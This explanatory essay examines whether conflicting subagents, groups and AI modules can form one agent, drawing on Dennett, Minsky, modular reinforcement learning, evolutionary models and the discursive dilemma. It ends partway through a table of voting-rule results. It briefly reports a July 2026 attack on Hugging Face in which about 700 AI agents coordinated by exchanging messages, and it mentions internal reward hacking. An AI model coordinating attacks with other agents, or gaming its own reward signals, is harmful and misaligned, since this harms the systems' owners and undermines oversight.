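# How one mind could form from many agents with conflicting aims

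## What does it mean for many agents to form one mind?

A person is still working on a half-written grant application at one in the morning. She wants to finish it, but she also wants to go to sleep. We could describe her as a single agent with two desires, who weighs missing the deadline against being exhausted the next day and chooses whichever seems less bad. We could also describe her as having one part that aims to finish the application and another that aims to get to bed, in which case what she does depends on which part prevails.

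The same choice of descriptions comes up for an animal that is both hungry and afraid, a body of many cells, a committee, and a group of AI programs working on one task. Each is a whole that seems to act, made of parts that seem to have their own aims, some of which conflict. Philosophers ask what would make such a whole one mind. Decision theorists ask whether its conflicting aims could ever form one consistent set of preferences. Neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists study brains and bodies in which something like this may already have happened.

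### What counts as an agent

An agent is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as pursuing aims based on information. A subagent is an agent that is part of a larger system. A composite agent is an agent whose parts are also agents. By these definitions, the woman at her desk is certainly an agent, but she is a composite agent only if treating her as having one part that aims to sleep and another that aims to work helps predict what she does. It might not, because "Part of me wants to go to bed" may be just a figure of speech.

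The idea that agency is a matter of successful prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, one finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. With the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to follow. One assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. A player who expects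 a chess computer to leave a knight alone, because the computer would lose a rook by taking it, is using the intentional stance and needs to know nothing about the program.

For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to something must help us predict behaviour that we couldn't already predict. Otherwise, as he points out, even the lectern in his lecture room would qualify as an agent. We could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But we already knew it would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same test applies to committees and to parts of people.

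A more serious worry is that this definition makes agency depend on the observer. Dennett's first statement of the idea, *Intentional Systems* (1971), can be read this way, since it defines a thing as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. By 1981 he had a better answer. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians whose physics is good enough to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they had no notion of what he believed and wanted, they would still miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

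The stance works badly when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks there may be no fact of the matter in these cases about exactly what they believe. Two rival interpretations may work about equally well, and the presence of one pattern does not rule out another. He is writing about rival interpretations of one whole person, but applying the idea to a person and her parts seems a modest extension. The one tired woman and the contest between work and sleep could both be real patterns in the same behaviour, so long as each description predicts something.

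### Minsky's society of mind

The best-known account of how a mind could be built from smaller things is *The Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It proposes that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes that produce intelligence when they join in the right ways. Minsky calls these processes "agents", though most of them are much too simple to count as agents in the sense above. The idea drew heavily on his work with his colleague Seymour Papert on a robot that stacked blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts how they found that no single method was enough even for this task. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there.

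Minsky's standing example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, and it calls on simpler agents to find a block, grasp it and put it on top. From outside, Builder appears to know how to build towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky therefore uses a second word, "agency", for any assembly of parts considered by what it accomplishes as a unit. Builder knows how to build towers only as an agency, because no single agent, including Builder itself, has that knowledge. To predict what Builder does, one must know which agents work for which as well as what the agents are.

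Minsky holds that a theory of mind must explain minds by things that have no thoughts or feelings of their own, or it is circular. The theorist must check at every step that no agent is itself intelligent, and must replace any agent that has a complicated job with a group of agents that have simpler ones. Otherwise the theory is like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

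Minsky's own example of conflict is close to that of the woman at her desk. In *Emotional Exploitation*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, he describes falling asleep over a technical theory until he imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to develop the same technique. The flicker of anger kept him awake. (Challenger was actually a friend in a different field, with whom he had recently argued.) In Minsky's account, the process called Work could not switch off the one called Sleep directly. But anger interferes with sleep and a fantasy can arouse anger, so Work could use a fantasy to keep him awake. He supposes that we evolved without a direct switch because an animal that could simply turn off its hunger would be in danger of starving.

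Minsky argues that when two agents cannot settle a conflict, both lose control to other agents. He calls this the principle of noncompromise. Suppose Builder is in dispute with Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Minsky suggests that the longer the dispute lasts, the weaker their common superior, Play-with-Blocks, becomes against competitors such as Play-with-Dolls. If the dispute continues, Play itself weakens, and Eat or Sleep may take over.

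The scheme is attractive, but according to the book's glossary, nobody had yet simulated its theories, partly for lack of computing power and partly because Minsky had not specified them clearly enough.

### When the parts already have aims

Minsky wanted to know how intelligence could come from parts that have none. The parts of a composite agent are already agents, so the question is how several of them could become one. Explaining this in terms of agents isn't circular, as long as the explanation isn't also meant to show where agency comes from in the first place. For example, one can explain how a parliament reaches a decision without explaining how its members come to have minds.

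Minsky's scheme has room for such parts, which he calls agencies. He defines a goal as the description of a desired state, held in a mechanism that acts to bring the present state closer to it. He adds that a person's many agencies may each have different goals without the person being aware of them. By this definition, Work and Sleep might well qualify as subagents, but the switches inside Builder do not.

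A subagent has aims, so unlike a switch, it can be worse off by its own standard as part of a larger system, and it may act to undermine that system. What we know about voters, firms and treaties may not apply to the parts of a mind. Minsky reserved the word "community" for organisations of people because he did not want to suggest that a mind resembles one in any particular way. Anyone who applies voting theory to the parts of a brain must first show that those parts have the kind of preferences the theory requires.

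It also matters whether the parts disagree about aims or about facts. In a conflict of aims, subagents rank outcomes differently even when they agree on the facts. Builder and Wrecker could both register that the tower is eight blocks high, but Builder would still aim for a ninth block and Wrecker for a loud crash, so measuring the tower again would not help. In a conflict of beliefs, subagents disagree about the facts themselves. *Papert's Principle*, an excerpt from the same book, gives an example, though Minsky does not use this label. Two agents called Tall and Thin contribute to a child's judgement of which of two things is more. Tall's activity counts for "more" if something is taller, and Thin's counts for "less" if it is thinner. When it is both, Minsky has an administrative agent above them report nothing, so that the question passes to other agencies. Tall and Thin serve the same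 purpose, and if the thing is a glass of juice, a measuring jug would settle their disagreement.

Real cases mix the two. Whether the woman at her desk could finish in an hour is a question of fact, and her optimism and fatigue may lead to different answers. Whether finishing is worth a wretched morning depends at least partly on what she values. A rough test is whether the conflict would remain even with full agreement on the facts.

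### Acting together, acting as one, feeling as one

People who say that many agents have formed "one mind" may mean any of three things. Coordinated behaviour requires only that the parts adjust to one another well enough to produce an orderly result. Unified agency requires that one can predict what the whole does from its own aims and information, an approach called the intentional stance. Unified consciousness requires that there is something it is like to be the whole, as one subject with one point of view.

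Motorway traffic is coordinated but has little else that would make it one mind. Thousands of drivers keep their distance, let others merge and mostly avoid collisions, each on the way to a different place. One could say that the traffic "wants" to keep flowing, but this doesn't help us predict what it will do, since we can already predict the same behaviour from the drivers' separate aims and the rules of the road.

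Social insects are a harder case. The nests of *Macrotermes* termites usually reach 6 or 7 metres, though the insects are only a few millimetres long, according to a survey of insect building that Ananthaswamy (2026) quotes in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*. Nests this large show impressive coordination, but their size is no evidence that the colony is an agent. Ananthaswamy also reports a more relevant result from 2025, when researchers from Canada and Germany showed that simple agents such as individual bees, interacting by simple rules, are mathematically equivalent to a single large agent that interacts with many environments in parallel. This gives some reason to treat a swarm as one learner, at least in the idealised model. Formal tests of collective agency are meant to determine when such a description is warranted.

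Ananthaswamy wrote in response to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 700 AI agents took part after finding a way to exchange messages. He says he does not equate their activities with a mind in Minsky's sense. The messages are evidence that the agents coordinated, but further evidence is needed to show that the group had aims of its own.

Even if a group passes every test of unified agency, it does not follow that the group is conscious. The test for agency concerns what a system does, and Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies it to any predictable system "whatever its innards". In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stich quotes him as holding that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. If consciousness depends at all on how a system works inside, then predicting the system's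 behaviour successfully does not settle whether it is conscious.

One objection is that sophisticated behaviour does reveal something about an agent's inner workings. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. As the device gains eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of choosing its own fuel supplier, its inner organisation suits fewer and fewer other tasks, until in practice only one reading of its states remains. This is a good argument that capable agents must represent their surroundings, but representing a cold room is different from feeling cold. For someone who thinks that feeling is just a matter of having the right organisation, rich agency would be evidence of consciousness, but that premise needs its own defence.

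Groups face a further difficulty, which philosophers call the combination problem. Even if every member is conscious, it is unclear how the members could together make up a single conscious subject. Conversely, someone can have unified experience without being unified as an agent. The woman at her desk presumably feels drawn to both the bed and the deadline within a single experience, yet she wavers between them.

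### Two senses of "emergence"

Writers often say that a mind "emerges" from its parts. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) says the word covers two very different claims. A phenomenon is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level, and strongly emergent when nobody could deduce those truths from lower-level truths even in principle. His example of the weak kind is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by simple rules. Some of these grids produce patterns called gliders, which few people would guess from reading the rules, even though the patterns follow strictly from the rules and the starting position.

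The strong sense of emergence is the older one in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Emergent Properties* quotes C. D. Broad, who in 1925 described properties of a whole that no one could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also distinguishes a weak form, which is compatible with the view that everything is ultimately physical, from a strong form, which is not.

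Unified agency needs only weak emergence, which involves no new law of nature. Dennett's Martians could calculate everything a composite agent does from the motions of its particles, but the higher-level description would show them a pattern they had overlooked. On this understanding, saying that one agent has emerged from many means that treating the whole as an agent is informative and that this was not obvious from the parts.

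The dispute is about consciousness, which Chalmers holds is the one clear case of strong emergence. He thinks that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. If he is right, the link between brains and experience depends on additional fundamental laws, although he still expects that, in our world, duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate their experience. The philosopher Mark Bedau concludes instead that we are now entitled only to a robust form of weak emergence. Both of Chalmers's arguments rest on judgements about what one could deduce or coherently conceive, and a physicalist can reject those judgements. But the physicalist would still have to say which facts about the parts and their connections make a whole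 conscious, and accurately predicting what the whole will do next does not identify those facts.

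## Why would a mind have parts whose aims conflict?

Internal conflict seems to waste time. While the woman at her desk wavers between working on her application and going to bed, she is neither writing nor sleeping. A single process that weighed the harm of missing the deadline against the harm of a bad night's sleep, and then acted on the result, would seem to serve her better. Natural selection ought to favour animals that decide this way, since an animal that hesitates between eating and fleeing risks doing neither.

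Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analyze decision-making structures mathematically and find that the best version of a system designed for a single purpose can still include "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This result does not require the parts of an animal to have different evolutionary interests, as genes within one body sometimes do. Conflict can therefore arise inside a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective as a whole.

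### The argument from limited resources

Livnat and Pippenger's result holds "under natural physiological limitations". This qualification matters because if a brain took no resources to build and run, the best design would be the one that made the best decisions. A real animal is limited to the designs its resources can support, and the best of these may have features that would otherwise be pointless.

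An invented example, not taken from Livnat and Pippenger, shows how this could happen. An animal has to choose between foraging and hiding. Its hunger and the danger outside each have four levels. The hungrier it is, the more it gains from a meal, and the greater the danger, the more it loses on average by going out. Its one purpose is to leave as many offspring as possible, so it should forage whenever the gain is larger than the loss. A table listing the right action for every combination of hunger and danger needs sixteen entries.

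Now suppose the animal has room for only eight. It can use four of them to turn each level of hunger into a push towards foraging, and the other four to turn each level of danger into a push towards hiding. If the stronger push always wins, the animal does exactly what it would have done with the full table. Yet one part pushes for food however many predators are outside, and the other pushes for safety even if the animal is starving.

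The saving grows quickly with the number of needs. Six needs with ten levels each would require a table of a million entries, but six separate parts would need only sixty in total. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computing burden of a standard learner grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe its situation. Researchers who build learning machines call this the curse of dimensionality.

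The split can also lead the animal to choose badly. Suppose hunger slows the animal, so the same predator is more dangerous when the animal is hungry. The expected loss now depends on both hunger and danger, and eight separate numbers may no longer be enough. The animal may sometimes forage when it should hide, which the full table would prevent.

A sceptic could say that this animal has no subagents, only one process that does two separate sets of calculations. That seems fair, since we hardly need the intentional stance to predict the behaviour of four stored numbers. The case for subagents is stronger when each part has to learn for itself how to get what it needs.

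### Four needs and one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built parts with conflicting aims in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They compared two artificial agents that had to keep four internal quantities near a target, much as an animal regulates its water or blood sugar. Both agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions bring reward.

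Each agent moved around a grid where four resources lay at the corners of a square. Being near a resource raised the matching quantity, while all four quantities fell by 0.004 at every step, so no single spot could satisfy every need. The agent started in the middle with each quantity at 0.5 and a target of 5. It could perceive only a three-by-three patch of the grid, and it had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

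One agent had a single neural network and a single reward. At each step, the reward was the amount by which the agent's overall drive had fallen. The drive was √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is the distance of one quantity from its target. The other agent had four smaller networks, or modules. Each module received the same information as the single network, including all four internal levels, but its reward depended on just one quantity, for which the drive is d². Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

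Since the modules had the same information but different rewards, their disagreements were conflicts of aims. A module responsible for water, for example, already has the information that the agent is short of food, but it earns no reward for acting on it.

The four modules shared one body, so the agent needed a way to choose between the moves they favored. For each possible move, every module estimated how much future reward the move would bring it, a figure known as a Q-value. The agent added up the four estimates and took the move with the highest total. Suppose the food module values a move north at 3 and a move east at 1, the water module values them at 0 and 2.5, and the other two modules value both at 0. North scores 3 and east scores 3.5, so the agent goes east. Adding the estimates makes sense only if all the modules measure value on the same scale, so the experiment gave every quantity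 the same target, starting level and formula.

Reinforcement learners usually need to make some random moves, or they may settle for the first tolerable habit they find. Dulberg and colleagues started their agents with entirely random moves and reduced these to one in a hundred over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single learner did better when this period was longer. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did as well as the best single learners or better even with a period of one step. The researchers hypothesize that the conflict itself produces exploration. When the water module prevails, the agent goes to the water, and the food module learns about a place it would never have led the agent to.

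They also tested how 50 agents of each kind coped with a sudden change. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, they fixed the fourth quantity at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agents had reached a stable balance sooner before the change, and they kept the other three quantities near their targets after it. The single learners lost their balance and did not clearly recover.

The comparison was careful in one respect, because Dulberg and colleagues searched for the setting at which the single learner performed best and used it for both agents. That setting made the agents very short-sighted, with a reward one step later counting for only half as much. Their short-sightedness probably helped to hide a flaw in the modular method. In standard Q-learning, a module values a move as if it will also choose every later move, which is false if three other modules share the body.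 This error should matter more for agents that look further ahead.

The result of the sudden change is harder to interpret, because the two agents had different reward formulas. The fourth quantity, fixed at 20, is 15 away from its target, and the single learner's formula raises this distance to the fourth power, so changes in the other quantities barely affect its reward. Suppose another quantity improves from 2 units off target to 1, while the remaining two are exactly right. The module responsible for it earns a reward of 3. The single learner would also have earned 3 before the change, but by the published formula it now earns about 0.03. Its failure may therefore come partly from a formula that gives little reward for meeting other needs once one need is far off target, and only partly from being a single learner. Rewarding a single learner for reducing the plain sum of the four squared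 distances would test this, but the 2022 paper does not include that test.

Dulberg and colleagues continued the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compared the two designs in various simulated environments. The modular agents again explored without outside prompting, coped better with change, and continued to do well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to the modules' exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this work as an extension of earlier models with a single learner, though that listing is not a replication.

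The 2023 paper suggests that the same principles may explain why people have so long described themselves as having "multiple selves". That is possible, but a design's success in simulation is only weak evidence about how humans came to be the way they are. The simulated networks were also small and learned everything from scratch, so the results do not show that a large modern AI system, which starts a new task already knowing a great deal, would explore better if it had conflicting parts.

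These modules were also selfish in a fairly harmless way. Each learned to predict its own reward, and nothing in its training encouraged it to exaggerate to get what it wanted. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) model a brain in which exaggeration is a real concern. Different brain systems compete for limited resources, and only the system itself has information about how much it needs for its task. A coordinator has to divide the resources without being able to check. The paper shows that the coordinator does best by capping what each such system can have. Presumably the cap will sometimes leave a system short when its need is real. Limited resources can therefore make it worth dividing a mind into parts, and also bring those parts into conflict.

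### Protection against mutations

Brains also have to work despite errors in how their design is copied from one generation to the next. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) ask which kind of decision maker would leave more descendants under these conditions. Their modular design has two advisory modules, each of which recommends an action. A third, motivational module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own inherited standard. In the alternative "unitary" design, all three modules connect directly to one another and jointly produce a single response.

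Suppose a squirrel is most likely to survive the winter if it stores 100 nuts, and all three modules start with that number. A mutation then shifts one adviser to 140. The motivational module still selects 100, because that is its own standard. If a second mutation moves the standard to 110, the squirrel still stores 100 nuts, since 110 is closer to 100 than to 140. In the unitary design, either mutation would have changed how many nuts the squirrel stores.

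To see what this does to a population, Bisin and Iantchev sort its members by age and by the number of mutations in each module. They build a matrix that shows how much each group contributes to every other group in the next period. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the population eventually multiplies each period. Every entry in the modular population's matrix is at least as large as the matching entry in the unitary population's. They prove that the modular population grows strictly faster in the long run in a stable environment, even if the modular design saves no energy.

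Much of this follows from how the model counts damage. It assumes that every mutation in a unitary decision maker affects behaviour, while in a modular one the number that do never exceeds the number in the worst-damaged module. If a densely connected brain can absorb small faults, as large artificial neural networks often can, there is good reason to question the assumption about unitary decision makers. The model also assumes that harmful mutations are at least as common as the mutations that reverse them, and that animals mate only with their own type.

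For a changing environment, Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design can respond to smaller changes than the modular design can, but uses more energy. The modular design still does better unless its precision is below a critical level, in which case it misses changes that matter.

Their numerical example shows how common conflict could become. Mutations and reversals each occur with a probability of 0.0001 per generation, and no decision maker can survive more than four harmful mutations. In an environment that never changes, 63 per cent of the population ends up with modules that disagree about what to do, as a by-product of having a spare adviser. Almost all of these decision makers still take the best action, because only mutations that don't affect fitness can accumulate in the long run.

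If the environment switches back and forth every generation, the figure rises to 78 per cent and the conflict does affect behaviour. In any generation, 45 to 90 per cent of the population takes an action that is not the best available. The population benefits from this variety because some members already suit the next environment or need fewer mutations to do so. An individual may not benefit, since some decision makers have a different adviser that is right in each environment and still take a mediocre action in both.

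The two advisers seem to conflict in their beliefs rather than their aims. Both recommend actions for the sake of reproductive success, and Bisin and Iantchev themselves refer to "conflicting models of optimal behavior". The model gives a good reason to keep a second opinion when the first may be faulty. It gives less support to the idea that evolution would build a mind from parts with different aims, which is closer to what Dulberg and colleagues simulated.

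### When conflict is only a cost

Livnat and Pippenger conclude that an optimal system can contain conflict, but this doesn't mean that any particular conflict is part of an optimal system. To show that the woman's late-night wavering is useful, one would have to identify the limit her brain is coping with and show that no design within that limit would do as well without the wavering.

Her conflict could just as easily be left over from the past, since electric light and grant deadlines are recent. Bisin and Iantchev contrast their model with two that treat conflict this way, one by Dasgupta and Maskin and one by Netzer. In those two models, multiple selves evolved to deal with particular choices our ancestors faced and do not conflict in the evolutionary equilibrium, so the conflicts we observe today are a remnant of that past. A conflict could also be a malfunction. These possibilities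 would look much the same to someone watching her stare at the screen.

Conflicting parts can also leave the whole worse off. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes networks of simple agents that each maximise their own utility while constraining one another. Their conflicting interests generally keep them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility. Dulberg's modules had an advantage over such agents because the larger agent they belonged to added up their values before every move, and no module could act alone. This arbitration may therefore explain much of the good results.

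Some of the advantages that Dulberg and colleagues found should also be attributed to specialisation, which does not require conflict. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes artificial systems in which one module learns to predict what the senses will register next, while another learns to control movement. Their objectives differ, but the predictor's objective does not favour one movement over another. In other systems, a high-level controller sets goals for the modules below it, and its own objective keeps priority. Only the advantage in exploration seems to come from conflict itself, and the single learner could get at least some of that exploration from random moves.

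A mind with unlimited capacity and a single purpose would gain nothing from conflicting parts, because it could always work out what a set of modules would do and then do the same or better. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a forum post, suggests a possible exception. Inconsistent preferences might protect an agent against internal reward hacking, in which, roughly, part of the system registers success without achieving anything. If so, even a mind with plenty of capacity might have some use for a part that the same false signal would not satisfy. This is still a conjecture, and the post is largely a search for the mathematics that could make it precise.

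All of this assumes that the mind has a single purpose. If it had several ultimate aims and no way to compare them, greater capacity would let it work out the consequences of each choice more accurately, but the conflict would remain.

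## When does a group of agents count as a single agent?

The four modules that Dulberg and colleagues built are easy to regard as one agent because they shared one body. A court or a company has no body of its own, and its members may disagree about almost everything it does. People still say that a court found a driver negligent, or that a company wants to enter a new market. Such statements might only be shorthand for what most of the members think and want.

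The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that certain groups are literally agents, over and above the people who compose them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. These conditions don't require a brain, so a firm could meet them as well as a person or a robot.

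List argues that some groups do qualify, on the grounds that social scientists cannot explain their behaviour otherwise. Economists apply the standard model of a rational actor to firms, and a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being does. If we need to ascribe aims to a firm in our best theories, List argues, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has them. A critic can reply that ascribing aims to the firm is convenient but not necessary, because a full account of every manager's decisions might also explain its behaviour, though at much greater length.

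The argument applies only to some groups. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and List says the same of workers on strike, even if they share an intention and all benefit from acting together. *Collective Wisdom* attributes the difference to organisation. The monetary policy committee of a central bank, unlike a crowd in the town centre, has a procedure for forming joint judgements. A group can still count as an agent when its members are in a power struggle over its objectives, if we need the group's aims to explain what it does overall.

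### Why a group cannot copy its majorities

The most obvious way for a group to form joint judgements is to take a majority vote on each question, but the resulting judgements can be inconsistent. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of a court with three judges. By law, the defendant is liable only if his negligence caused the harm (p) and he had a duty of care towards the victim (q).

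| | p: negligence caused the harm | q: duty of care | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q", because a different pair of judges supports each premise and only Judge A belongs to both. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma.

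In a more extreme case he describes, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority, so a chairperson who took a vote on each one and drew the conclusion would announce that the group was in favour.

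*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proves that no systematic mechanism, whether majority voting or a cleverer rule, can solve the problem in general while meeting some undemanding conditions. The court example shows why this is so if the court must accept or reject every proposition, only the number of votes matters, and the number needed is the same for every proposition. Two judges believe p, two believe q, and two believe that "p and q" is false. If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three claims and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, the court still contradicts itself, because it rejects p but also rejects the claim that "p and q" is false, which commits it to "p and q".

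A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. It could require unanimity, but it would then fail to decide many pressing questions. It could let the votes on the premises settle the conclusion, as the chairperson does, but this treats some propositions differently from others. Or it could keep the vote on the conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Pettit presents this as a choice between following the members' views on every issue and having a rational set of views as a group. Many patterns of votes allow both, but no group can count on its members voting in one of those patterns.

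Pettit thinks a group cannot live with the contradiction if it has a purpose to pursue. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to increase other spending as well. Each member may have a budget that adds up, but because they want to pay for their plans in different ways, a majority may still favour each policy. The party would then have a programme it could not carry out without borrowing. Actions based on contradictory judgements cannot all advance the same purpose, and the party would become a laughing stock. It therefore has to let some of its earlier decisions limit its later ones, even when the majority now prefers otherwise.

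Once a group does this, Pettit argues, it is an intentional subject in its own right, because its judgements can differ from those of its members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* rejects this argument after testing it empirically. It concludes that the dilemma shows only that we expect more rationality from an individual than from a majority vote, not that a group's attitudes differ from its members'. This is hard to accept in the case of the employees, whose group can favour a sacrifice that all of them oppose. But one could reply that each employee also wants to follow the agreed procedure, so the result does reflect what they want, all things considered.

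Members can also vote strategically. Suppose the court derives its verdict from its votes on the premises. Judge B thinks the defendant is not liable, but honest votes would produce the opposite verdict. If Judge B falsely votes "no" on p, p fails and the defendant is found not liable. The court's judgements are still consistent, but to predict them we have to know what Judge B wants. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that treating the group as one agent is the best way to predict it.

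### Replacing many decision makers with one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this question about prediction into a mathematical test. They start with a detailed causal model that includes every member of the group, then look for a simpler model in which one rational decision maker replaces several members. "Rational" usually means that the decision maker gives a best response, meaning that in any circumstances it chooses whatever maximises the expected value of its goal, given what everyone else is doing.

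The group counts as one agent if the simpler model makes the right predictions, including predictions about what happens after someone intervenes. There are two ways to make such a prediction. We can change something in the detailed model, work out how all the members respond, and then summarise the outcome. Or we can translate the change into the terms of the simpler model and work out how its one decision maker responds. The results must agree:

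P[M; y](τ(V)) = P[M\*; ω(y)](V\*)

Here M is the detailed model, y is the change and V is the outcome. The function τ summarises the outcome, ω translates the change, and the starred letters belong to the simpler model. If y is no change, the equation requires only that the simpler model match what the group ordinarily does.

Interventions matter because many models can fit ordinary behaviour. Suppose a committee has approved every application for ten years. It may be pursuing some goal that approvals serve, or it may be approving them out of habit. To find out which, one could change what happens after an approval and see whether the committee changes its decisions.

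Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to the actor-critic, a common kind of learning system. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims to obtain actual reward, yet the whole system appears to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had earlier suggested that the system could be drawn as a single reward-seeking agent, but had not explained why this was legitimate.

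In an invented example, a lamp can be off or on, and the chance of a reward is 0.2 when it is off and 0.9 when it is on. The lamp ends up on with probability 0.1 after action 0 and 0.6 after action 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 for action 0 and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two chances of reward are swapped, the critic's predictions become 0.83 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted reward would also choose action 1 in the first case and action 0 in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every setting of the probabilities.

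This also solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for inferring incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the lamp. But the combined agent has one, because the lamp affects its reward.

The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate and that the problem has only one step. The simpler model also leaves out the critic, so it cannot represent someone tampering with the critic's predictions. If that happened, the actor would maximise a false prediction, and the system might stop pursuing reward. The actor and critic therefore count as one agent under changes in the outside world, but not under every change inside the system.

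### Fixed parts and shared goals

Some parts of a system have rules for responding that never change, whatever happens in the rest of the system. A smoke alarm, for example, would react to smoke in the same way even if its ringing started fires. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that such parts cannot together form a non-trivial agent, which is one whose way of responding differs between at least two sets of circumstances. The result holds when the simpler model keeps all the different inputs to these parts distinct, and every change one could make in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

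The proof is that the parts have fixed rules, so they respond to a given input in the same way in all circumstances. Since the simpler model does not merge any inputs, the same must be true of the whole. If the model did merge inputs, a fixed rule could look flexible. Suppose an alarm rings for smoke and ignores steam, but the model records both as "something in the air". When the household starts burning more toast, the alarm will seem to have become more sensitive.

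This makes the test stricter than Dennett's intentional stance in one respect. A chess program that never changes would not be a non-trivial agent in a model that gives it the whole position as its input, because it would go on protecting its king even if the rules changed so that losing one's king won the game. Dennett would still call it an intentional system, since we can predict its moves from its goals. But the proposition provides no reassurance about groups made up of people or learning machines, which do adapt.

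A group can fail the test even if all its members have the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two agents and one shared payoff, which we can imagine as two friends choosing separately between two restaurants. The outcome is worth 2 to each friend if both go to the better restaurant, 1 if both go to the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the worse restaurant is a stable outcome, since neither friend gains by switching alone. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the better restaurant, so the one-agent model makes a wrong prediction.

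How the agents in a group respond to one another can matter more than whether they want the same thing. If each friend chose as though the other would then respond in the best way, both would go to the better restaurant, and they would pass the test by behaving as one agent. The actor and critic pass even though their goals differ.

### Five countries choose how much to pollute

A group may also resemble a single agent only to some degree. To measure this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and asked how well one could predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. A citizen's utility is

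U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is that of the whole world. Citizens gain from some pollution at home, lose from too much of it, and suffer from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. Each country votes on its level of pollution, and the votes settle into an equilibrium in which no citizen can gain by acting differently.

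The simpler model replaces the 1,000 citizens with five countries. Each country's utility has the same form as a citizen's, with its own values of a, b and d. The researchers then intervened on the citizens by lowering a, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

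They tried three voting rules. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments remove the incentive to misreport preferences, as Judge B did. In median voting, the country adopts the middle value of the levels its citizens vote for. Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and that citizen's preferences determine the level.

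| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
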